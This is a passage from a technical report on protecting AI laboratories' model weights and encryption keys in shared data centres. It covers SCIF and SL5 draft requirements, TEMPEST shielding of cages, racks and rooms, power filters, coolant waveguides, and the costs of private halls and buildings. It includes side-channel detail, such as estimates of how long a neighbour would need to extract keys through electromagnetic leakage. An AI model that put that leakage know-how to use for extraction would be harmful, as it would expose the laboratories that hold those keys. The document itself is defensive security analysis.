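Government practice for SCIFs is more useful here because the rules account for other occupants of the same building. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says it is critical to identify the other occupants of shared and adjacent buildings, without illegally collecting information on Americans. It adds that extra protection may be necessary in areas with diplomats from countries that pose a serious technical threat.

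An agency can compare a proposed site with classified lists of technical threats, which a private laboratory normally can't see. The laboratory might know the names of all its neighbours but not know which foreign services are active nearby or what equipment they have.

A government TEMPEST specialist reviews the plan for each SCIF and decides whether it needs countermeasures such as radio shielding. The rules call for shielding, at the specialist's direction, if the site processes information electronically and the signal is still too strong at the edge of the inspectable space. A SCIF in the middle of a large base might therefore need none. In a shared data hall, the edge is usually the tenant's own wall or mesh, so the signal has almost no distance in which to weaken and a specialist would be much more likely to require a shield.

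The specifications also include the TEMPEST checklist. In 2012, the editors removed its references to inspectable space at the request of the TEMPEST Advisory Group, but the record of changes doesn't include a reason. The term still appeared in the rule on shielding walls in the 2020 version.

Several rules about pipes and wires would be hard to meet in a typical colocation hall:

- Utilities that serve other areas must not pass through a SCIF unless the official who approves the site accepts a protective measure. If the landlord's water main or busway crosses the laboratory's cage on the way to another tenant, it breaks this rule.
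- Electricity should enter at a single point. Critical racks often have two separate power feeds, so the laboratory would have to bring both in at the same place or ask for an exception.
- The builder should keep openings in the boundary to a minimum. A liquid-cooled hall needs a supply and a return pipe at least, as well as power, data and fire protection.

Under the rules for SCIFs, surrounding layers of security can count towards protection, such as a fenced compound or a building with controlled entry. In the United States, an approving official can accept such a layer and allow guards up to 15 minutes, instead of five, to respond to an alarm at a SCIF that keeps material outside approved safes. Building access controls count only if the organisation that owns the SCIF manages them or has a formal agreement about them. A laboratory could negotiate a similar agreement with its landlord,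 though this wouldn't stop a neighbouring tenant who has permission to enter the building.

In countries outside the United States with a high or critical technical threat, the government has specially trained technicians monitor uncleared workers from the start of construction on public or administrative areas next to the SCIF. A laboratory that rents a hall abroad would rarely have the right to watch builders next door, and would often arrive years after they had finished.

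The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims that their prefabricated rooms or containers are ready for approval as SCIFs may be inaccurate. An agency has an official who checks the finished room, but a laboratory that buys a "SCIF-grade" enclosure has to arrange its own check.

### Requirements in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that brings together engineers from frontier laboratories, government security specialists and colocation providers. Its March 2026 draft takes its name and target from RAND's five security levels, which are nonbinding recommendations.

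The draft is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls. Its three controls for physical protection are escorts, double-door entrances and PE-19(1), none of which is in any of NIST's baselines. The acknowledgments list security officials at Anthropic, OpenAI and Fluidstack, among others, as contributors, with a note that being named doesn't imply agreement with everything in the draft.

The draft requires every computer with network access to protected information, including those in offices, to be in a Red Zone, a room that meets a suitable selection of the SCIF rules. A laboratory with its own data center could therefore still have a problem with neighbours if its researchers connect from a rented floor in a San Francisco tower.

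| Requirement for a Red Zone | Details | Difficulty for a tenant with a mesh cage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete enclosure | Walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, and no windows unless a safety code requires them | The tenant has to build a room inside the hall |
| Acoustic protection | Enough insulation to prevent listening through the boundary | Mesh blocks almost no sound |
| Radio shielding | Stops electromagnetic signals from leaving the room | The shield has to cover the top and bottom as well as the sides |
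| Dedicated power conditioning | Prevents analysis of the power line | A UPS that other tenants share would probably not qualify |
| Restricted access | Two people with the highest of five levels of vetting are always present, and escort everyone else | The landlord's electricians can't work there alone |

Acoustic protection in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) is mainly meant to keep conversations from being overheard. The same protection around a data hall would also muffle the fans, whose noise can reveal how much power the servers use.

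The systems that process the most sensitive models must also be housed in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, a US government specification. The draft's overview lists this requirement, but its detailed guidance on PE-19(1) repeats only the room shielding and power conditioning. A later version should make clear whether a laboratory needs both shielded rooms and shielded racks.

The draft is stricter than the SCIF rules in one respect, because it requires protection against emanations in every Red Zone and does not let a specialist decide that distance is enough. This suits a tenant with almost no inspectable space, but it could be wasteful on a large private campus. Thiergart and colleagues allow a laboratory to select fewer of the SCIF rules if it worries only about the theft of weights and keys, not about sabotage or the theft of research ideas. Emanations mainly threaten weights and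 keys, so either selection would probably include the shielding.

The draft does not explicitly ban other tenants from the building. It defines a Black Zone as an area with no network path to protected information, and allows Black Zones in the same facility as Red ones. A neighbour's cage fits that definition if its network is completely separate from the laboratory's. But the definition covers only network connections, so the shield around the Red Zone would have to be good enough whether the Black Zone is an empty corridor that the laboratory's guards patrol or a hall full of a hostile state's equipment.

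The requirement for power conditioning also implies more protection than the equipment can provide, since conditioning can remove much of the fast ripple in the supply but can't by itself hide slow changes in load. A future version could specify whether the aim is only to block fast signals that might contain keys, or also to conceal when a training run starts and ends.

### References that need attention

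The draft tells laboratories to protect Red Zones according to a US document called TEMPEST/1-92. Its full title, *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics*, suggests that it covers laboratory tests for equipment. Such a test could show how much a server emits, but not how to join a room's metal panels, where to put power filters or how far to keep a neighbour's cable from the wall.

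A private laboratory would also have trouble using the test, because the excerpts of the US test standards that Kuhn describes omit the limits. The 1995 US guidance on red and black installations would be a better reference for a building because it covers whole facilities.

The draft cites the 2014 edition of the CNSS instruction on selecting controls, although CNSS issued a newer edition in 2022. The edition matters because the complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's level for cloud services that handle information up to Secret, which incorporates the CNSS instruction. The draft doesn't describe how these classified cloud services are kept separate from other companies in commercial buildings. If the Task Force could publish even a general account of these arrangements, AI laboratories would have a real example to copy.

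### What the SL5 draft leaves open

An appendix lists questions that the Task Force hasn't settled, and the answers could decide whether a shared building is acceptable at all.

The most important question in the draft is whether a Weight Enclave, the network that holds the most sensitive models, needs its own rack, its own room or its own building. If a separate rack were enough, a laboratory could put shielded racks in a room that also held its less sensitive machines. A private hall, or perhaps a solid-walled suite, would meet a room-level rule. A building-level rule would presumably exclude every other tenant, since it would make little sense to allow other tenants' equipment in a building where the laboratory's own office computers were banned.

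The required attenuation for racks is also undecided, and could be set by the full NSA specification or a weaker one. A weaker specification would make cooling, maintenance and cable entry easier, and might be enough if the room around the racks were shielded too. In a shared hall without a shielded room, the racks would have to provide all the shielding. The right level therefore depends on how the isolation question is settled and on how much a rack of server GPUs emits.

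Another question is which of the government's TEMPEST zones a Red Zone belongs to. A Red Zone on a private campus might have more than 100 metres of controlled space around it, while one in the example cage would have at most six metres. A single classification for all Red Zones would be either too strict for the campus or too lenient for the cage.

The draft also asks how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression between separate Red Zones. These zones all belong to one laboratory, which could install extra equipment in each if it owned the building. A colocation tenant has the same technical problem with neighbours it doesn't control, but the appendix doesn't mention that case. A solution that is safe between a laboratory's own zones might not be safe with a hostile neighbour. For example, a laboratory might accept a shared UPS that let one of its teams see another team's load,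 but not one that let a hostile neighbour see it.

Finally, the draft lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the company's own Red Zones, but raises the question of whether this is worth much compared with government approval. Its value is doubtful because the officer works for the same executives who want the GPUs running, and refusing to certify a hall in a tight market could delay a model by months. The officer may also lack the classified threat information and emission limits that a government specialist would use.

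A laboratory could reduce the conflict of interest by hiring an outside testing company, giving it the power to fail the site and having it repeat the measurements after every major change. The testers could report by how many decibels the room and racks weaken the signals, and whether they could detect the GPUs' workload from the neighbour's side of the wall. They would face the same shortage of public limits, so someone would still have to decide whether the protection was good enough against a state attacker.

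## How far can a cage or caged suite be protected?

A standard mesh cage keeps people away from a tenant's racks but does little to weaken the radio signals the racks emit. A tenant can add shielding with metal racks, a metal room, and filters on the lines that cross the boundary. Government specifications call for shielded rooms that weaken radio waves by 60 to 100 dB. That performance is hard to maintain in a room full of AI racks, which need regular repairs and a lot of power and coolant.

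### Why mesh lets radio waves through

When a radio wave reaches a metal sheet, the metal reflects or absorbs most of its power. The wave drives currents in the sheet, and a gap interrupts them and acts as an antenna that sends part of the wave on. How much gets through depends on the longest side of the gap compared with the wavelength. A common approximation for a single gap is

attenuation in dB = 20 · log₁₀ (wavelength ÷ (2 × longest side))

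At 1 GHz the wavelength is 30 centimetres, so a single mesh opening 5 centimetres across gives about 10 dB of shielding. The whole mesh gives less, because the leakage from its many openings adds up. A gap of 15 centimetres, half a wavelength, gives no shielding.

A long gap can leak radio waves even if it is too thin to see. If a cage door touches its frame only at the hinges and the lock, the gaps between those points may be a metre long, and radio waves above about 150 MHz can pass through them. Many cages also have no metal roof or floor. Without a roof, the 12 by 20 metre cage in the example building has an opening 20 metres long, which lets through almost all radio waves above 7.5 MHz.

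The mesh is unlikely to stop the lower-frequency magnetic signals from voltage regulators either. Blocking those takes thick, continuous metal, but painted cage panels often make poor electrical contact with each other. Cables and pipes also carry signals through the boundary, however fine the mesh is.

Solid walls alone do not prevent leakage. Builders of SCIFs sometimes put metal foil between two layers of plasterboard and fold it a few inches onto the floor and ceiling. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the screws that hold the second layer pierce the foil, and a barrier only in the walls cannot match a six-sided metal enclosure. SCIFs built this way often rely on distance from the edge of the site for the rest of their protection, but a colocation tenant cannot.

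### One ten-billionth of the power

Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks for the most sensitive models to meet NSA 94-106, the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994). The standard covers frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, and In Compliance Magazine gives its highest required attenuation as 100 dB. At that level, one ten-billionth of the power gets out.

Two other government documents give useful comparisons. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, published *Criteria for the Design, Fabrication, Supply, Installation and Acceptance Testing* (1999) for walk-in shielded rooms. NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026) is a newer template from the US Navy's engineering command for buildings, and covers bolted rooms of under 50 square metres. Its figures are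 defaults that a project can change.

| Specification | Magnetic fields | Radio waves | Power filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Tests from 1 kHz to 1 MHz | Up to 100 dB; tests up to 10 GHz | 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz |
| Communications Security Establishment | 55 dB at 10 kHz, 95 dB at 200 kHz, 100 dB at 1 MHz | 100 dB from 400 MHz to 10 GHz | 100 dB from 14 kHz to 10 GHz |
| NAVFAC | 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 50 dB at 10 MHz | 60 dB up to 18 GHz | 100 dB from 14 kHz to 10 GHz |

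Even 60 dB of shielding would leave the neighbour across the aisle with a slightly weaker radio signal than a listener 1,000 metres away in the open; 58 dB would make the two equal. But a room built to NAVFAC's default values would do worse against slow magnetic signals. The neighbour receives these about 73 dB more strongly than a listener only 20 metres away, and the room would remove at most 50 dB of that advantage.

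The difference between 60 and 100 dB of shielding matters more for keys than for model weights. In the earlier example, a 1 MHz signal with a ten-thousandth of the noise's power could carry a 256-bit key in under 2 seconds. If 60 dB of shielding weakened the signal and the receiver's noise stayed the same, the key would take at least 20 days. With 100 dB, it would take more than 500 years. The 70 billion weights would take over 100 million years even with 60 dB.

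### Shielded racks

A shielded rack is a metal cabinet with conductive seals around its door, metal honeycomb over its air openings and a filter on its power inlet. A laboratory can buy a few of these racks for its most sensitive machines and take them along if it moves. The copper links between GPUs in the same rack stay inside the shield, and links to other racks can run over optical fibre.

Opening the door of a shielded rack exposes every server inside, so a technician replacing one part has to stop the sensitive work or let it leak. A worn seal or a copper cable added later can also ruin the shield. AI racks need a large power filter because a 120 kW rack on a 240-volt three-phase supply draws 167 amps per phase.

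Racks are awkward to test because the standard methods suit rooms. For magnetic and electric fields, NSA places two antennas on opposite sides of the wall, separated by 61 centimetres plus the wall's thickness. A full rack has little space for the inner antenna. NSA lets manufacturers test a similar sample at the factory if the buyer doesn't need the enclosure built on site, but testing a sample doesn't measure how the buyer's own pipes and cables will affect the shielding. The Communications Security Establishment wrote its criteria for rooms and decides case by case whether they can apply to racks.

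### A metal room inside the suite

A shielded room lets people work on one rack without exposing the others. NAVFAC describes rooms built from panels, each made of steel sheets glued to both sides of a wooden core 19 millimetres thick. Steel channels clamp the panels together with a screw every 7 to 10 centimetres, so the tenant can dismantle the room and rebuild it elsewhere. The floor and ceiling need the same panels as the walls. Rows of springy copper-alloy fingers around the door press against the metal to close the gap.

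Seams are harder to shield at higher frequencies because the wavelengths are shorter. On filter cabinets, NAVFAC limits the spacing of the cover screws to about a tenth of the wavelength of the highest frequency to be blocked. That is 3 centimetres at 1 GHz but only 3 millimetres at 10 GHz, so the builder also has to fit a conductive gasket between the screws. Corrosion, dirt or a stray screw can still make the seam leak.

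Suppose the laboratory puts a room 6 metres wide, 8 metres long and 3 metres high in the middle of its cage. The room holds ten racks and leaves 3 metres of clear floor along the cage's long sides and 6 metres at the ends. The laboratory can use this space to inspect the walls and keep neighbours from placing an antenna directly against them. A room that filled the cage would hold more racks but leave no space for either.

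To test a seam, a technician runs a handheld receiver along it. NAVFAC requires repairs wherever the shielding changes abruptly by more than 10 dB. Technicians then test the whole room at frequencies between 1 kHz and 10 GHz, preferably with the transmitter inside and the receiver outside. NSA requires at least one test for every 17 square metres of surface, which means 11 tests for this room, plus tests around doors, filters and joints. The weakest result sets the rating for the whole enclosure.

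For radio-wave tests, NSA asks for 6 metres between the transmitter and the wall "where practical". The example room is too small for this in most directions, and placing the equipment 6 metres outside the wall would put it in the neighbour's aisle or cage. The tester would have to use a shorter distance and record it. The neighbour could also receive the test signal and learn where the room leaks.

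### Filtered power and fibre-only data

An unfiltered power cable can carry signals out of a shielded room and radiate them like an antenna. A power filter reduces this leakage with coils that resist fast changes in current and capacitors that divert fast signals to the metal case. The filter's input and output need separate metal compartments, because otherwise signals can bypass the filter through the air.

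Filter ratings are the only figures used here that come from a supplier. In *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, Currie (2023) gives a range of 16 to 4,800 amps for filters made by MPE, the company he directs. He describes the industry benchmark for mains filters as 100 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. A filter that meets this benchmark would cover the 40 to 100 kHz ripple from server power supplies, but a buyer who wants to meet NSA's specification would need separate evidence of performance from 1 to 10 kHz.

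Large currents can weaken a filter by saturating the magnetic cores of its coils, so the Communications Security Establishment requires the full 100 dB of attenuation at loads from 10 to 100 percent of the filter's rating. NSA requires every power filter to run at full load for ten hours before its test, with a temperature rise of no more than 25°C. Capacitors can also fail with age.

For data, the Canadian agency strongly recommends replacing copper lines with fibre wherever possible. The fibre enters through a narrow metal tube that blocks waves below a cut-off frequency. This frequency depends on the tube's width, but glass or plastic inside the tube also lowers it. Completely filling a 10-millimetre tube with glass would roughly halve the cut-off, from 17.6 to 8.8 GHz, so the tube could fail a test at 10 GHz. One copper wire through the same tube would weaken the shielding far more, and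 NAVFAC bans even the metal strengthening wires found in some fibre cables. The laboratory has to inspect the tubes after any cabling work and test them along with the room.

### More than a megawatt in a small room

Most of these specifications predate AI racks. In 2026, a rack of 72 GPUs typically draws 100 to 140 kW, and some newer designs draw more. At 120 kW each, the ten racks in the example room would draw 1.2 MW, or about 1,670 amps per phase.

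The largest filter that NAVFAC suggests in its template is rated at 100 amps. A builder would need 17 of these for each phase and more for the neutral conductor, although a few of the large filters that Currie describes could replace them. A second supply to each rack can double the number of filters. Currie warns that filters take up space, produce heat and leak some current to earth. NSA allows them to lower the voltage by up to 2 percent. If all of that loss became heat, the landlord's cooling would have to remove 24 kW.

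NAVFAC puts the filter cabinet on the outer surface of the shield. A tenant should keep it inside the cage mesh, since anyone who could open it might attach a sensor or a wire that bypasses the filter. The landlord's electricians would still need some escorted access to the supply.

The floor panels must also carry the racks, which can weigh around 1.4 tonnes each when full, without bending enough to open a seam. The tenant can't bolt racks to the concrete below without making holes in the shield. NSA leaves the floor load to the contract, so the tenant must tell the supplier what it plans to install, including any heavier racks it may want later.

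### Openings for air and coolant

Air and coolant can pass through the shield in metal tubes that work like the one for the fibre. Below a tube's cut-off frequency, the electric and magnetic fields can't form a travelling wave and fade quickly. For a round tube filled with air, at frequencies below about a third of the cut-off,

attenuation in dB = 32 × length ÷ inside diameter

The formula comes from NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988). A tube five times as long as it is wide, the minimum in NAVFAC's newer document, provides 160 dB of attenuation. Air vents use a honeycomb of small metal tubes because one wide duct would have too low a cut-off frequency. A single square cell 6 millimetres wide and 25 millimetres deep provides roughly 100 dB at 10 GHz. A whole panel provides somewhat less because the leakage from its cells adds up.

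Even liquid-cooled racks usually release some heat into the air. If 15 percent of the 1.2 MW does so, and the air warms by 12°C as it passes through the room, the required flow is

180 kW ÷ (1.2 × 12) = 12.5 cubic metres per second

At 3 metres per second, this takes about 4 square metres of honeycomb for incoming air and the same for outgoing air. The smallest vent in the NAVFAC template is 30 centimetres square, less than a fortieth of the area needed in each direction. The laboratory could instead put air coolers inside the room and carry the heat out in water, so the room would need only small vents for breathing air.

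A waveguide blocks a smaller range of frequencies when filled with water than with air, because water slows radio waves to about a ninth of their speed in air and lowers the cut-off by the same factor. A pipe 100 millimetres wide would block waves below 1.76 GHz if empty, but only those below about 0.2 GHz when full. Water absorbs signals near 10 GHz very strongly, so protection is probably weakest between a few hundred megahertz and a few gigahertz. NAVFAC says pipes wider than 100 millimetres may need an insert. An insert of narrower tubes raises the cut-off, but it also increases the pressure needed to pump about 29 litres per second, the flow that removes 1.2 MW with a 10°C rise in water temperature.

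Each pipe also needs a non-conductive break just outside the room, at least 15 centimetres long according to NAVFAC. The break works well when the pipe is empty. The Communications Security Establishment wants fire pipes to stay dry until there is a fire, partly because water could make the room fail its electrical isolation test, which requires at least 10,000 ohms between the shield and the building.

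Coolant pipes are always full. If the coolant conducts as well as typical tap water, a 15-centimetre length in a pipe 100 millimetres wide has a resistance of only about 400 ohms. The laboratory would need about 8 metres of plastic in each of the supply and return pipes to pass the Canadian test. A purer coolant would reduce that length, and a specialist might accept a lower resistance after measuring the signal on the pipes. NSA asks for 10 megaohms, which cannot be achieved with ordinary coolant.

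### Doors, repairs and upkeep

NAVFAC's 1988 handbook calls doors the weakest link in a shield. It cites an Army study in which some types of door lost as much as 15 dB of shielding in four months of routine use. Newer doors may last better, but a loss of that size would let out 32 times as much power. A key that took at least 20 days to recover in the earlier calculation could then take as little as 16 hours.

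An open door weakens the shielding even more than a worn one. The Communications Security Establishment recommends a double entrance, with two doors that can't both be open at once, if people open the door more than ten times an hour or if it is open for more than 4 percent of operating time. A powered door that takes 20 seconds to open and close would reach the 4 percent limit with about seven openings an hour. A room of ten racks might need only a few visits on a normal day, but engineers could easily exceed the limit during installation or after a major fault. A double entrance takes up space in an already small room, and it must be long enough to hold a replacement rack if the shield is to stay closed during deliveries.

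Heavy use also wears out the door mechanism. NAVFAC advises against doors tested for fewer than 50,000 openings and closings. A door used 50 times a day would reach that number in under three years, and one used ten times an hour around the clock would reach it in about seven months. NAVFAC also wants the owner to keep spare filters and twice as many spare gaskets as the room uses.

NSA expects an enclosure to keep its attenuation for five years with ordinary maintenance, and the Canadian agency recommends retesting at least every five years. That interval is too long in a shared hall, so a laboratory could run a quick test each month and after every repair, and repeat the full test each year. It could also keep a receiver permanently in the clear space outside the room to detect periodic signals from its own GPUs.

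### What still gets out

A neighbour can point a receiver at the room every day without anyone noticing. The neighbour might detect a failing seal before the laboratory does, and can wait for the door to open. The laboratory relies mainly on its own measurements to know what the neighbour can pick up.

The filters also let through slow changes in power use, so the upstream supply and the landlord's meter can still show when a training run starts and stops.

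The tenant also needs the landlord's consent, because the room changes the floor load, coolant pipes, sprinklers, smoke detectors and emergency exits. The landlord may require the tenant to remove the room when the contract ends. If forced to move to another hall, the tenant would have to rebuild and retest everything.

### Which workloads could run there?

Encryptors and the servers that store keys are the best candidates for shielding because they use little power, need few visits and fit in a shielded rack with small filters. Protecting the keys is worthwhile even if the GPUs stay in an ordinary cage.

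Running a finished model is harder but defensible if it needs only a few racks, the software rarely changes and the laboratory can switch machines off before a repair. A supporter could point out that Horvath and colleagues needed 2 million recordings of an unshielded card, taken from one metre away, to get partial evidence about three weights. Even 60 dB of shielding would leave an eavesdropper with a millionth of that signal's power. By the simple distance formula, the same shielding would cut ModelSpy's range from 6 metres to 6 millimetres.

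A sceptic would answer that a state may do much better than the public attacks, and that a neighbour can wait years for one bad seal. Nobody outside government can say how much attenuation is enough, because there are no published measurements of a full GPU rack. This objection is strong for a model that a state would spend $1 billion to steal, but weaker for a commercial model that faces less capable thieves and whose laboratory can show regular test results from the neighbour's side of the wall.

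A large training run is a poor fit on either view because it can need hundreds of racks, frequent repairs and coolant pipes far larger than those in the example. Its start and end would also still be visible on the power supply. Small training jobs, such as adapting a finished model for one customer, could run in the same room as inference.

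## What do a private hall and a dedicated building add?

A laboratory that rents a whole hall no longer shares the room with other tenants' racks. One that rents a whole building may also have no other tenants above it and control some of the ground outside. Both arrangements put more distance between its machines and a listener, and distance, unlike a door seal, doesn't wear out. But other companies are usually still involved in the power, cooling and cabling.

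Suppose the laboratory in the example building now needs 10 MW. At 120 kW each, 80 GPU racks would use 9.6 MW, leaving 0.4 MW for storage and network equipment. If each rack takes up 3 square metres, including its share of the aisles, the racks would just about fill the original cage of 12 by 20 metres.

### A hall without neighbours

The laboratory could instead rent the entire ground floor, a hall 30 metres wide and 40 metres long. If the racks stand in a 12-by-20-metre block in the middle, the nearest wall is 9 metres away, slightly more than the 8 metres that German rules treat as a minimum. But the upstairs tenant's racks are still 5 metres above, which is less than that minimum.

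The nearest neighbour has therefore moved from 1.2 metres to 5 metres away, which weakens the signal by about 12 dB according to the simple distance formula. If the upper floor were empty, the nearest neighbour would be 9 metres away, behind the side wall, and the reduction would be 17.5 dB. A bigger hall on the same floor would not weaken the signal further until the laboratory dealt with the tenant upstairs.

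A single-storey building avoids this problem and may be cheaper to build. JLL adds 20 percent to construction costs for multistorey data centers in the Americas. But single-storey buildings need more land, so they are harder to find in cities. A top-floor hall has neighbours below instead of above, but the landlord's cooling equipment is often on the roof, where contractors visit regularly.

The racks cover only a fifth of the private hall, and the laboratory controls the empty floor around them and can search it.

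### What the laboratory can bargain for

Many landlords build electrical equipment in blocks, each sized for one hall, so a 10 MW tenant has a reasonable chance of getting its own UPS and distribution units. The tenant can also ask for its own cooling pumps and pipes. If the landlord can no longer sell the same capacity twice, it may charge up to 20 percent more.

The laboratory should also ask where this equipment is located. If it is in a separate room, the landlord's engineers can maintain it without entering the hall. If it is in the hall, they need regular access, and the laboratory has to negotiate notice, escorts and a list of approved people.

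The upstairs hall is harder to get. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that tenants in Silicon Valley increasingly negotiate expansion rights, which reserve space they may need later. A laboratory could use such a right to keep other companies out of the hall above, but if a company already rents that hall, the laboratory has to wait until it leaves.

Renting the upper hall and leaving it empty would cost as much as renting another 10 MW. The tenant might also have to pay for unused electricity. According to CBRE, "take or pay" clauses, which require tenants to pay for at least 60 to 85 percent of their reserved power, are becoming common in the United States. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the minimum payment for an empty 10 MW hall would be $5.3 million to $7.4 million a year.

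These clauses can help a laboratory hide when a training run ends. If its contract has an 85 percent minimum and its load falls to 4 MW, it has already paid for another 4.5 MW, which it could use for meaningless calculations without increasing its electricity bill.

The landlord is unlikely to give up control of the main switchgear, the meet-me room or the riser, since other tenants depend on them. A locked section of the riser is a more realistic request. The landlord also cannot easily change contracts already signed with other tenants.

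### Three kinds of dedicated building

A laboratory can lease a building that stands alone on its plot, lease one building on a campus with other tenants, or own a building and the land around it. In the comparison below, each building has one floor, the same size as the private hall, with the same block of racks in the middle. The distances are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Where controlled ground ends | Distance from nearest rack | Signal compared with the neighbour across the aisle | Authority over the ground outside |
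|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building on a shared campus | Outer wall | 9 m | 17.5 dB weaker | Landlord |
| Leased building on its own plot | Fence 20 m from the wall | 29 m | 28 dB weaker | Tenant, if the lease covers the plot; the landlord usually keeps a right of entry |
| Owned building with grounds | Fence 91 m from the wall | 100 m | 38 dB weaker | Owner, except where utilities have a right of way |

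A campus can look better protected than it is. CBRE mentions one in Stafford County, Virginia, where Stack Infrastructure plans 19 buildings with a total capacity of 1 GW. A fence and guards can keep the public off a campus like this, but if different companies rent the buildings, their staff and contractors are already inside the fence and may be allowed to park next to the laboratory's wall. The landlord can search the roads and car parks, and the laboratory would need a contract that requires the landlord to do so on request.

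When a leased building stands on its own plot, the lease determines where the controlled ground ends. Some leases cover the land up to the fence. Others cover only the building, and the landlord keeps the car park and the yard where the generators and chillers stand, so the controlled ground ends at the wall, as it does on a campus.

An owner can search its grounds at any hour and remove whatever it finds, which comes closest to the government's idea of inspectable space. Its authority ends at the property line, so it can't search a van on the public road or prevent someone from building a warehouse on the other side of the fence.

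Keeping strangers 100 metres from every rack takes a rectangular plot of about 11.5 acres. Keeping them 1,000 metres away would take about 1,000 acres, more than twice the size of the campus Nebius is building in Missouri. The extra land could be affordable because it needs no electricity. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) describes a sharply widening gap in value between land with and without power, although an owner next to a data center might still ask for the price of powered land.

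Distance and shielding work best against different signals. Distance at the owned site weakens radio waves by 38 dB, much less than the 60 dB that a fairly modest shielded room provides. If all 80 racks share a rhythm, their signals can add up at a distance and cancel as much as 19 dB of the 38 dB. Distance works better against the slow magnetic fields from voltage regulators, which would be about 83 dB weaker at a fence 29 metres away than across the aisle. The modest shielded room would weaken them by at most 50 dB. A dedicated building therefore makes slow magnetic signals a minor concern, but the laboratory may still want to shield its encryptors and key servers against radio leakage.

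### Who is still inside

In a turnkey building, which the landlord hands over ready for servers, the landlord's engineers often still run the generators, UPS and chillers. In a powered shell, the landlord provides the building and an electricity supply, and the tenant installs the rest and chooses who maintains it. Data Center Frontier reports that powered shells are becoming more common in Silicon Valley, partly because developers can deliver them faster.

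CBRE also reports a move toward triple-net leases, under which the tenant takes on taxes, insurance and the maintenance of common areas. Paying for maintenance does not give the tenant a say in who carries it out unless the lease grants that right separately.

If the laboratory rents its GPUs, the single tenant is the cloud provider. The provider's technicians handle the servers, so they are much closer to the signals than a neighbour in the next cage would be. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST's draft makes operators, tenants and model owners share responsibility for security, but concentrates on operators. Here the operator is the GPU cloud, and the laboratory can hold it to the measures for operators only through their contract.

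A dedicated building still has the electricity company on site, too. The company may own a substation or transformers there, and its crews need access to them. Its meter also records the laboratory's load more cleanly than a meter at the entrance to a shared building, where other tenants' loads are mixed in. A sensor on the supply line outside the fence would have the same advantage.

Escorting all these people takes a large staff. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two fully vetted people to always be present in a Red Zone. If this applies day and night, it amounts to 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. A large site can provide this staff more easily than a small one. The staffing requirement is also a good reason to put transformers and chillers outside the Red Zone, where the landlord and the utility can reach them.

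### Costs

Landlords usually price wholesale space by power, not floor area. CBRE found asking rents of $160 to $185 per kilowatt per month for 10 MW or more in Northern Virginia in the first half of 2026. At those rates, a 10 MW tenant would pay about $19 million to $22 million a year, plus electricity. If separate power equipment added 20 percent, the annual rent would be about $23 million to $27 million.

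Small tenants can pay more per kilowatt than large ones and still get a cage rather than a private hall. According to CBRE, the average asking rent for 250 to 500 kW in the main North American markets reached $196.25 per kilowatt per month in late 2025. Location may explain part of the difference from the 10 MW figure, which covers only one market.

Estimates of the cost of a new building vary widely:

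- JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* forecasts a worldwide average of $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026, or $113 million for 10 MW.
- CBRE gives $14 million to $16 million per megawatt for the most demanding high-density buildings, or $140 million to $160 million.
- CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports Cushman & Wakefield's range for the United States and Canada as $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, or $89 million to $233 million. This excludes the chips.

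The middle estimate is probably the best guide to the cost of a building for AI racks. JLL's figures for individual cities are for air cooling, and JLL adds 10 percent for liquid cooling. The consultancy Turner & Townsend puts that premium at 7 to 10 percent, according to Global Construction Review. A 10 MW building could also cost more per megawatt than these averages, because a fence, a gatehouse and a guard force cost nearly as much for a small site as for a large one.

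The equipment inside would cost more than the building. MIRI's figures for protecting GPU racks imply that each rack costs about $4 million, so 80 would cost about $320 million. A $150 million building adds a lot to that, but the laboratory can use it for several generations of hardware.

### Minimum sizes and waiting times

A laboratory that needs only 10 MW may be too small for most new single-tenant buildings. JLL uses 50 MW as the standard size in its cost comparisons, and the 19 buildings planned for Stafford County would average about 53 MW. Leasing 50 MW to get a building to itself would cost the laboratory $96 million to $111 million a year at Northern Virginia rents, five times the rent for the 10 MW it needs. Growing demand for urban sites of 2 to 20 MW may eventually produce more buildings of a suitable size.

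Tenants may face a long wait even for a private hall. Landlords have already committed all the capacity due to open in Northern Virginia in 2026. In Chicago, CBRE expects no block of 5 MW or more to become available this year, and no large adjoining blocks until late 2027 at the earliest. Data Center Frontier reports that no data center in Hillsboro, Oregon, has 5 MW available in a single block.

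In Atlanta, tenants sign for turnkey single-tenant buildings about a year before completion. For build-to-suit projects, which a developer designs around one tenant, they sign about two and a half years ahead. A laboratory that signed for a build-to-suit building in October 2026 would move in around April 2029, near the end of the period in which the SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be ready.

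A new site can take longer because it has to wait for a grid connection. CBRE considers waits of two to four years common in established markets, according to Area Development. Facilities Management Advisor reports that JLL found an average wait of more than four years in primary markets. The same JLL research found that data center equipment takes an average of 33 weeks to arrive, and that more than half of projects in 2025 ran at least three months late.

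Some of the steps can overlap. In slides for developers, JLL (2025) allows 6 to 12 months for zoning approval, 12 to 18 months for the power study and design, and 12 to 24 months for extending power lines. Major power equipment takes longest, at four to seven years. A 10 MW site might avoid some of these delays if the local network can supply it without a new high-voltage substation. It might also avoid some political obstacles. For example, New York's one-year pause on environmental permits applies only to data centers that need 50 MW or more.

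Buying an existing building avoids most of the wait. Data Center Frontier describes a large financial company in the New York area that bought a 249,000-square-foot data center instead of continuing to compete for leased space. The buyer would still have to check for old cables, other companies' rights of way and tenants whose leases haven't ended.

### What the laboratory gives up

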